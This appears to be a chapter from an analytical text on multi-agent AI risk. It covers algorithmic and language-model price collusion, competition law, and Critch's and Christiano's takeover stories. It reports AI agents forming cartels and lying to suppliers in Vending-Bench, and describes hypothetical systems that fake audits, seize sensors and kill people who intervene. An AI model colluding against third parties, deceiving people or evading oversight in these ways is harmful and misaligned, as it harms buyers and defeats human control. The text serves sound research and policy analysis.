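Two agents that bargain badly can lose a deal that both their principals wanted. Sellers' agents can also cooperate too much, as the two village shop managers did when they stopped undercutting each other.

Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted because it harms a third party. In a market, the third party is usually the buyers, whom none of the sellers' agents represent. This is the opposite of the failures described so far, in which the principals themselves were harmed.

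In explicit collusion, sellers communicate to agree on prices, as when their managers meet to set one. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without exchanging messages. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can do this for years because each owner can see the other's sign and knows that a price cut would start a price war.

Economists usually require more than high prices to call something collusion. The economist Joseph Harrington defines it as a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level.

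### Why colluding sellers need to punish price cuts

The best-known experiment on collusion between pricing programs is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their basic market, two firms sell similar products, and each customer buys from one of them or not at all. Suppose each product costs £1 to make and there are 100 potential customers. Their demand formula then gives these results:

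| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both charge £1.47** | £22.30 | £22.30 | 94 |
| **Both charge £1.92** | £33.70 | £33.70 | 73 |
| **First charges £1.66, second £1.92** | £41.20 | £20.00 | 84 |

In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge £1.47, which economists use as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge £1.92. But if two separate firms both charge £1.92, either can earn more by cutting its price to £1.66. The other would then have a reason to cut its own price, and so on down to £1.47.

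The calculation changes if the firms meet again. Suppose one firm's price cut would make both return to £1.47 for good. The firm gains £7.50 once and then loses £11.40 in every later period. Let *δ* be what a pound in the next period is worth today. Cutting the price doesn't pay if

11.40 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 7.50,

which is true whenever *δ* is above about 0.4. A firm that changes its prices every day would normally have a *δ* very close to 1. Repeated meetings also made language models more cooperative in the social dilemmas described earlier, so the same arrangement can be good or bad depending on who else is affected.

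When both prices rise from £1.47 to £1.92, 21 of the 100 customers stop buying and the rest pay 45p more. By economists' usual measure of what buyers gain from a market, the buyers lose about £39, while the firms together gain about £23. Welfare regret falls to zero if we count only the two owners as principals, because they could not have done better, but the combined welfare of owners and buyers falls by about £16.

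### How two pricing programs learned to charge more

In a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items, more than a third of sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Calvano and colleagues tested whether such software could learn to collude without anyone asking it to. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so the researchers built their own pricing programs and let them compete in a simulated market.

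Each firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each entry estimates the current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. Here a situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, so the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

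In every period, the program does the following:

1. It finds the row for the prices that the firms charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes tries a price at random.
3. It records its profit and its rival's new price.
4. It updates the entry for the price it has just tried.

The update rule is

new entry = (1 − *α*) × old entry + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest entry in the next row).

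The learning rate *α* determines how much the latest experience counts. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95 and the old entry is £600. The program earns £34, and the highest entry in the next row is £620. The new entry is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (34 + 0.95 × 620), or about £603. Including the next row's highest entry makes the update reflect the rival's reactions. If a price cut usually leads to a row with low entries, the entry for cutting prices gradually falls.

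The programs experiment less over time. After *t* periods, a program picks a random price with probability *e*<sup>−*βt*</sup>. In the version Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, *β* was 0.000004, so a program still experimented about one time in seven after half a million periods.

The programs started with no information about the market and could not send each other messages. Each treated its rival's price as part of its environment. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of *α* and *β*. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row.

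They measured collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. Across all the combinations, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the version they studied most closely, equivalent to profits of about £32 per firm in the example above. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom as high as a monopolist's.

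### What happened after a price cut

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both carry on as usual.

The other program responded by cutting its own price. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the first cut. The program that cut first also charged a low price in that period, although it was now free to raise it again. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. The program that started it typically lost 3 to 4% of its long-run profits, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

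After a small price cut, both programs went below the reduced price. This would be odd if prices were drifting back to their earlier level, but it makes sense as a punishment. "Punishment" describes only the pattern of prices, not a motive, because each program is a table of 3,375 numbers.

The programs priced more competitively when they had little ability or reason to collude. Without a memory of past prices, they could not punish rivals, and their profit gain was small. When *δ* was 0.35, so that future profits mattered little, the gain fell to 16%. Much of that 16% could be due to rounding, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price.

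In about half the sessions, each program was doing the best it could against the other, and on average a program earned only 0.2% less than the best possible profit. An owner auditing the software would therefore find almost nothing to improve. Single-agent alignment can describe a program that fails to earn the profit its owner wanted, but these programs earn their owners more than they would get in a competitive market.

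The result survived many changes to the market:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| **Two identical firms** | 85% |
| **Three firms** | 64% |
| **Four firms** | 56% |
| **One firm's costs are a quarter of the other's** | 71% |
| **Demand varies strongly at random** | 70% |
| **A firm enters and leaves at random** | Below 60% |
| **100 possible prices instead of 15** | 70% |

The figure for four firms is perhaps the most surprising, because early experiments with people found tacit collusion common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. In some later experiments, however, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

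### Reasons to doubt the experiment

The programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods on average with middling values of *α* and *β*. If a firm changed its price every five minutes, learning would take about eight years and involve many random prices, which few owners would accept. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also notes that competitors may be able to exploit such programs.

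Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that profits start to rise long before learning is complete. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. This would help somewhat, but its benefit is limited because a program learns to coordinate with one particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had learned separately, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

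Another weakness is that both firms used the same simple algorithm. Collusion may well be easier between two copies of one design than between products from different companies. Design details also mattered. For example, the profit gain was lower when the programs could also choose very low prices, though it stayed above 60%.

Programs can also keep prices high without punishing one another. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak ran Q-learning programs in a market where firms choose how much to produce. The programs produced less than competitive firms would, which raises prices. They produced even less when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Under those conditions they could not have been punishing one another, and they probably produced so little because they had learned badly.

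Pricing software that ignores competitors can underestimate how much customers care about price. Suppose two hotels happen to raise their prices in the same week. Each loses few guests, because the other hotel has become more expensive too. If each hotel's program doesn't account for the other's increase, it may underestimate how much guests care about price and raise prices again.

Guests overpay in either case, but the cause of the high prices affects how long they are likely to last. If the cause is a mistake, a firm can make more money by switching to better software, and competition should eventually bring prices down. If prices stay high because rivals punish any firm that cuts them, no firm gains by cutting first.

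### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best-known evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charged for fuel and what they paid for it.

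Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. Stations that adopted it might have differed from the others already, perhaps because their owners were better at business. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption decisions at brands' headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but depend less on how that station is doing.

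Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had just been better at estimating what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations with a local monopoly. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This is consistent with the software reducing competition between them, which is how Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, interpret the evidence.

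The sizes of the effects are less certain than the pattern. Assad and colleagues' first working paper (2020) estimated that margins rose 9% for stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. People usually quote these figures, but a December 2020 revision no longer gives the 9% in its summary, so it is safer to treat both as early estimates than as the published result.

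The study also can't show how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulations. But a simple rule that matches any competitor's price cut within minutes could have the same effect, because the competitor would gain few customers before its cut was matched.

### Language models as pricing agents

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they can set prices for a business without training in its market. The owner can instruct them in ordinary language. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models as pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024).

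Fish and colleagues had language-model agents set prices in competition with each other, without telling them to collude or giving them any means of communication. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. When the researchers examined the agents' written reasoning, they found that worries about starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

Small differences in the instructions could lead to quite different prices, even when both versions sounded like harmless requests to make a profit. An owner might therefore end up with a colluding agent because of a phrase that neither the owner nor a regulator would notice. This sensitivity to wording also makes it harder to generalise from any one experiment.

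Agents can collude without charging the same price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied firms that chose how much of several goods to produce, and found that the agents divided up the market. Similarly, if one of a town's two bakeries made only bread and the other only cakes, both could charge more, and shoppers could not compare their prices for the same item.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied what happens when competitors use different AI systems. Lee had AI agents set prices for four firms over 200 periods, using the cheapest model from each of four AI developers. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. The agents could not communicate.

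In markets with four copies of the same model, the results depended on the model. Claude and Gemini markets earned 72 to 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and DeepSeek markets earned 24%. GPT markets earned none, so they failed to collude as measured by profit. But the GPT agents had drifted to prices higher than a monopolist's, which left their customers worse off than successful collusion would have.

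Mixing different models didn't reliably restore competition. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than one would expect from the models separately, because Gemini began with the highest prices. Markets with Claude were less collusive than expected, because Claude started lower and followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

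The models that raised prices gained least from the higher prices, while DeepSeek gained most. If firms switched to whichever model earned most, they might gradually stop using the models that lead prices up. This is a guess, because Lee's markets lasted only 200 periods and nobody could change models.

Anthropic reported collusion between its own Claude models in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the research, reports that the agents could fix prices through public signals even without direct contact. Copies of one model tend to make the same decisions, which may make such signals easier to follow.

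### Cartels among simulated vending machines

If agents can send messages, they can also collude explicitly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which the sellers had an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels without being told to. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63, the most that buyers were willing to pay.

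The instructions indirectly encouraged this by telling each agent to maximise its total profit and describing it as a pure execution algorithm. They didn't mention the law or customers. A human trader would know without being told that their employer doesn't want a criminal investigation. Whether an AI agent should infer this too is partly a question about single-agent alignment.

Andon Labs has tested many models in a longer simulation called Vending-Bench. In its competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. Each tries to make as much money as it can, and they can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices.

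A later contest involved Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating their prices after learning that they would compete on the same busy street. Reece (2026) quotes a description of one agreement, in which all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

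Sol gave up one cent per bottle to become the cheapest seller on the street. To deter such undercutting, punishment has to outweigh the gain from it, and an email promising not to cut prices doesn't reduce that gain. Explicit agreements between AI agents may therefore be less stable than tacit ones learned from experience, though explicit agreements can form much faster.

Andon Labs' reports on successive Claude models show how much this behaviour can change from one to the next. The figures come from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

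| Model | Price-fixing |
|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Proposed or joined cartels in all six competitive games |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time |

GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which competed against Opus 5.5, didn't collude either. This is encouraging for defenders of single-agent alignment because it suggests that developers can produce models that refuse to fix prices, even when the owner's instructions are only about money. But the models played few games, and all three lied to their suppliers.

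Refusing a proposal to collude is also easier than avoiding tacit collusion. Opus 5.5 could recognise a cartel when it considered joining one, but an agent that only watches its rivals' prices and sets its own may never face such a choice. The Claude agents in Lee's experiment, which used a cheaper model, earned most of a monopolist's extra profit without communicating with each other.

### What competition law can reach

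Competition law treats the two kinds of collusion differently. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a court has to find some sort of agreement. Two managers who fix prices by email have clearly made one. The law generally leaves petrol stations alone if they merely watch each other's signs, because they have not agreed to anything.

Competition law generally tolerates tacit collusion, partly because such collusion among people seemed too difficult to be a serious problem, and partly because it is hard to think of a remedy. A court can order managers to stop meeting, but it can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. Calvano and colleagues think pricing programs weaken the first reason, since their programs colluded without leaving any trace of an agreement.

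Explicit price-fixing by an AI agent mostly fits the single-agent account. It exposes the owner to fines, and in some countries to prison, so an agent that does it has probably failed to do what the owner wants. Tacit collusion doesn't fit nearly as well, because it is usually lawful, it makes the owner richer, and the owner may not know it is happening.

In an intermediate case, competitors all buy pricing software from one supplier. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. The supplier can coordinate prices without the competitors contacting one another. Recent legal action has mostly concerned this arrangement.

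In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which the software then used to recommend rents to their competitors. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents.

Some American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has barred firms from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from pressuring others into following its recommendations. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents.

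These measures target shared software and data. They would do little about two firms whose separate programs had each learned that price cuts are unprofitable. It's less clear how they would apply to competitors that independently use the same general-purpose language model, since the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it to set prices.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand copies of firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. Regulators could rerun a program's decisions a thousand times, which is impossible with a human manager's. They could force one program to cut its price, as the researchers did, and see whether the others retaliate.

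Such a test would have to include all the competing programs, because the programs in the experiment coordinated only with the partners they had learned with. For language models, the regulator would also need the exact instructions each firm used and the same version of the model. The regulator would still have to decide what to do about a program that has done nothing illegal.

### Earlier warnings from lawyers and economists

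Competition lawyers identified this problem before writers on AI risk took it up. In 2016, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke published "How Pricing Bots Could Form Cartels and Make Things More Expensive" in *Harvard Business Review*. The OECD issued a report on algorithms and collusion in 2017. American regulators held a hearing on the subject in 2018, and the British and Canadian competition authorities published papers on it that year.

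Writers on AI risk were slower to take up collusion between pricing agents, and didn't give it a central place until Hammond and colleagues' 2025 survey. They added little to the economics of pricing, but they treated price-fixing as one case of a more general problem. Economists ask whether firms will overcharge, a harm whose victims are already known and protected by law. Hammond and colleagues ask where else AI agents might cooperate against somebody's interests, including where no authority is watching for it. For example, safety schemes in which AI systems check one another assume that the systems don't collude.

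## Multipolar failure with no single responsible system

Harm could also come from a process to which thousands of people and machines each contribute a little. The process would continue even if any one of them dropped out. When two pricing agents collude, by contrast, an investigator can identify the programs involved and the customers who overpaid.

The best-known account of this danger is *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), a blog post published on 31 March 2021 by a co-author of ARCHES. It contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine causes it. The longest story develops the economic displacement of humans, which ARCHES had outlined.

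### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people may lead at different times.

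Critch thinks that on some routes to disaster, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not prevent the disaster, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all operate. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one member of a group away from a restaurant may find it easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person alone.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, describes it as explanation by roles. To understand a market, Gilbert would ask whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies have too much influence over their regulators, before asking what any particular firm is likely to do.

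A process this robust probably has a control loop, a mechanism that brings it back on course after a disturbance. If someone opens a window, for example, a thermostat turns the heating on until the room is warm again. Competition can have a similar effect. If one bakery refuses to buy a faster oven, its rivals can undercut it and take its customers, so most of the town's bread still comes from fast ovens. Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent, since nobody needs to intend the result. But someone who has identified the loop can predict where the process is heading without knowing which companies will take part.

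Some of these processes are beneficial. Critch supports Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI, because such competition might keep up with the industry when no single regulator could.

### The Production Web

In Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines planning with an understanding of language. Software companies use it to build assistants that can run a business, and managers find that the assistants can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade increasingly with one another until they no longer need anything from companies outside their network. They replace nearly all their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

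At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But governments can't work out how the companies produce so much, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

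Critch tells this story in four versions:

| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| **1a** | Software replaces managers first, and companies abandon the banks for digital currencies that governments can't follow |
| **1b** | Software replaces engineers first, and managers later |
| **1c** | Banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and other countries relax theirs |
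| **1d** | Independent trading programs make deals with almost every major company within 150 days, and win people over with free houses and food |

The fourth version is by far the fastest. Early in its second year, the trading programs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day until it runs out of materials. At that rate, one factory could become more than 60 million in ten days if none ran out.

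Automation makes companies more productive, the automated companies displace the rest, people lose control, and production consumes what people need to live. This sequence occurs whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether or not the banks adapt.

Critch's four versions illustrate what a RAAP is, but they are not evidence that the real economy contains the one they describe, because he wrote them all to end the same way. A proper test would take a model that could also end well, vary its details, and count how often it ended badly.

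The idea of an economy without people is older than the post. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 used the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that gradually stops taking human values into account. A reader pointed out the resemblance to Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac". Critch's contribution was to stress that the result may not depend on who takes which step. Later work on "gradual disempowerment" explores a similar loss of human influence.

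### Flash wars

War can follow the same pattern much faster. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officials watch the systems' reports and have public orders to retaliate. In both, one country's system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone. Having a person make the final decision doesn't help if that person relies on the same false report and has orders to retaliate.

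If we treated this as an accident and built better detectors, the risk of war would fall but remain high. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, and every false alarm starts a war. The chance of war within 50 years is then 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Halving the error rate reduces it to 39%. Critch accepts that better detectors would help, but points out that false alarms are this dangerous only because each side deters threats with threats of its own. A developer can find the faulty detector by testing one system, but the policy of mutual retaliation is part of the relationship between the two countries.

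One reader proposed a version in which the systems are loyal but less competent than their governments believe. The systems sincerely recommend a policy of instant retaliation, and the governments adopt it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion, doubted that leaders would give irreversible control to such incompetent systems, and expected any AI powerful enough for the job to forecast the danger reasonably well. The reader replied that leaders might assume that systems which outperform people in many other fields must also be good at forecasting this danger. That mistake is plausible, since in the tests by Jensen and colleagues described earlier, models gave consistent answers to fewer than half of the questions about escalation, despite being impressive at other tasks.

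### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch offers two explanations of how the Production Web would destroy humanity. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents would do it together, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. The obvious remedy is to give every agent strong preferences against marginalising or killing people. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure would lead to processes that first exclude people from control and then drive them extinct. This suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

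Both explanations can be true, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Critch considers both remedies valuable and perhaps necessary, but admits nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

Competition law could hinder the second remedy, as it could the shared control that ARCHES proposed. An agreement to slow down for safety might need an exemption, and regulators would have to make sure that the companies didn't also use it to raise prices.

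In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave failures without a clear culprit a prominent place in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. They sorted the risks by who is accountable, whether those people act together and whether they intend the harm:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** many people build or use the technology, and no one in particular is accountable for the result.
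- **Bigger than expected:** developers didn't expect the technology to have a large effect at all.
- **Worse than expected:** developers expected a large effect, but a good one.
- **Wilful indifference:** developers know about the harm and accept it as a side effect of making money or gaining influence.
- **Criminal weaponisation:** criminals use AI to do harm deliberately.
- **State weaponisation:** governments do, in war or in policing their own citizens.

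The Production Web is one of their examples of diffused responsibility. In another, closer to everyday life, employers who only want to avoid bad hires use a program to predict which job applicants are likely to be arrested, and they reject those applicants. Some of the people who can't find work then turn to crime, which makes the predictions come true.

The classification helps in deciding whom to hold accountable, but it doesn't establish how likely any of the six risks is.

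### Competition and the cost of holding back

Critch's post consists mostly of stories, but the Production Web depends on roughly four premises:

1. Competition rewards automation.
2. Firms that hold back lose ground.
3. Regulators fall behind.
4. Human needs stop constraining production.

The first is plausible, at least once software can do a job better and more cheaply than a person. But a reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy will always make the most efficient change. Large companies can survive for years without being efficient, and customers may object to dealing with machines. These obstacles would probably delay the scenario rather than prevent it, although people could use the extra time to change course.

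The second premise is more doubtful, because losing ground slowly may not matter much. Christiano made this point in the discussion under Critch's post. Suppose that owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the generous owner's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller. The owner's wealth would grow by a factor of

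10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup> ≈ 6,900,

which leaves the owner with 69% of the original share, in an economy 10,000 times larger. Christiano added that taxes typically redistribute far more than this.

Critch agreed that keeping people alive would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but expected that ignoring human values could bring a bigger advantage early on, while companies are racing to automate. For example, a company that must wait for its board to approve each deal could lose business to one that doesn't.

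### A six-week delay at Anthropic

One leading competitor has now held back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei, who runs the company, wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

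In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Dario's essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. The group would prefer a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown.

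One company's delay may do little to slow the field, for at least two reasons. Rivals may carry on without it, and Anthropic may lose little time if its other research continues during the delay. Only the first reason involves competition, so a small effect would not by itself be good evidence for a control loop. In early December 2026 the delay wasn't over, and nobody could yet tell whether Anthropic would lose customers or fall behind because of it.

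The delay could also achieve its stated purpose without slowing anyone else. A safer next model from Anthropic would be a benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived elsewhere on almost the same day.

A lasting rule might have more effect than a single delay. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this proposal in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is longer than the wait, probably because the rule applies to one model after another. Gould and Bostock still considered the effect modest, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

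People who work in the industry describe the pressure much as Critch does. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is no reason to dismiss its model, which Gould and Bostock used, but estimates from forecasters who favour a different policy would be useful.

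Amodei describes an opposite process, a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. If this works as Amodei describes, a company that holds back can change what its rivals do, unlike the straggler in Critch's example. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of their own company, and Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

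### Whether governments would fall behind

Governments could stop the Production Web if they acted early enough. In Critch's third version they try, but countries compete for the companies by relaxing their rules, as some now do by lowering taxes. Bringing a case against the companies also becomes difficult, because American competition law is largely based on whether consumers are worse off, and in the story consumers get excellent products for almost nothing.

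Shulman thought governments would do better than this. A few leading powers and their allies account for a large share of the world's economic output, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were even reasonably loyal and honest, they would warn leaders that the companies were about to kill everyone, including the leaders. With so few governments needed, an agreement to stop should be possible.

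Critch was less confident, and in 2021 personally guessed that there was at least a 10% chance of two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Critch said both estimates had already fallen over the previous three years.

Shulman's argument is convincing for the final stage of the story, when leaders can see that their own lives are in danger, but less so for the early stages, when everyone is getting richer and people can still dispute forecasts of the danger. It also depends on the advisers being honest, so the third premise is much more likely to be true if single-agent alignment has failed.

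### Christiano's objection: where do the resources go?

The fourth premise is that production continues without regard to human needs. Automated production might well stop depending on people as workers and customers, but people would still own the companies. Christiano asked Critch how a company aligned with its shareholders could end up using its resources against them.

An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition might force it to invest heavily. But none of this determines what happens to the proceeds, and the company could still pay them to its shareholders. If food or oxygen were running out, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity for the factories. And if the chief executive were an aligned AI system, it could explain to the board what was going wrong.

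Christiano also wondered why replacing people with aligned AI systems would make trade so much more dangerous. People already compete to produce things, and most of what they make eventually becomes something somebody wants. He therefore concluded that the companies in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An almost perfectly aligned system can still cause a disaster if small errors accumulate, just as 0.9999 is close to 1 but becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. This calculation is a little misleading because it assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way.

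Critch explained why people might stop correcting AI systems that run companies. At first, a company's board meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but they fail to agree on it, and competition law may make agreement harder.

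The boards face a prisoner's dilemma, which is the most persuasive part of Critch's answer. Each knowingly gives up some control to avoid losing business, and each would be better off if none did. The system follows its instructions when it skips the meetings, so an inspector who looked only at that decision would find nothing wrong with it.

Christiano objected that a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. He said the same of a system that behaves well only while someone can check it and knows that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths. This seems right on his definition, which concerns what a system is trying to do, because permission to act without supervision does not include permission to kill the owners.

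Critch also suggested that the parts of rival societies that focus on production would cooperate more easily than the societies themselves, because it is simpler to agree to make more of something than to agree on how to protect everything people value. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that if American and Chinese companies both make widgets, an American company that gives away its methods will do worse than one that sells them, and selling them is also better for America. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That is possible, but their shareholders would gain too, so it still doesn't explain why the shareholders stop receiving anything.

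Another reader suggested that the disagreement depends on how difficult the checks are. If a small team could correct the automated chief executive in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and the main problem is that competition discourages the board from spending those two days. If the checks take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. Evidence about how much effort it takes to keep a capable system aligned would therefore help to settle the disagreement.

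### What the two sides agreed on

Christiano and Critch agreed that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that some AI research could help with this. They also agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Critch didn't want existing alignment researchers to change subjects, but thought newcomers could do more good by studying cooperation among many parties. Christiano expected more from improving coordination between today's people and institutions than from most of the technical research Critch recommended.

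They did not resolve how better alignment would affect the timing of deployment. Critch thought companies would release systems as soon as the systems were reliable enough to serve the companies' own interests, even if they were not reliable enough to be safe for everyone. Much of the information about companies' plans was confidential, and neither expected to persuade the other in a comment thread.

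Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the Production Web story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would be much less plausible if either were missing. Critch agreed, and this is probably the best reading of the story. Competition explains why boards would accept machines they can't fully trust, and misalignment explains why the machines would use up their owners' oxygen. The story is therefore a poor example of loyal agents that harm their principals only through their interactions. Booking agents that overload a shared server are a much clearer example.

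### Christiano's own story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), published a week after Critch's post, describes a similar world in which AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. People no longer understand what the systems are doing, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether bank balances go up and whether cities stay safe in war games.

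Some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraudulent scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People respond sensibly by adding more cameras and audits, and by penalising any deception they later discover. These measures work for years, but the systems are still only trying to make everything look good to people, and other machines gradually take over building and running the sensors. In the end the machines seize the cameras and data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

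Competition matters here too, because although people remain able to shut the machines down for quite a long time, any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Shah thought the two stories described much the same failure, with Critch emphasising coordination and Christiano emphasising alignment.

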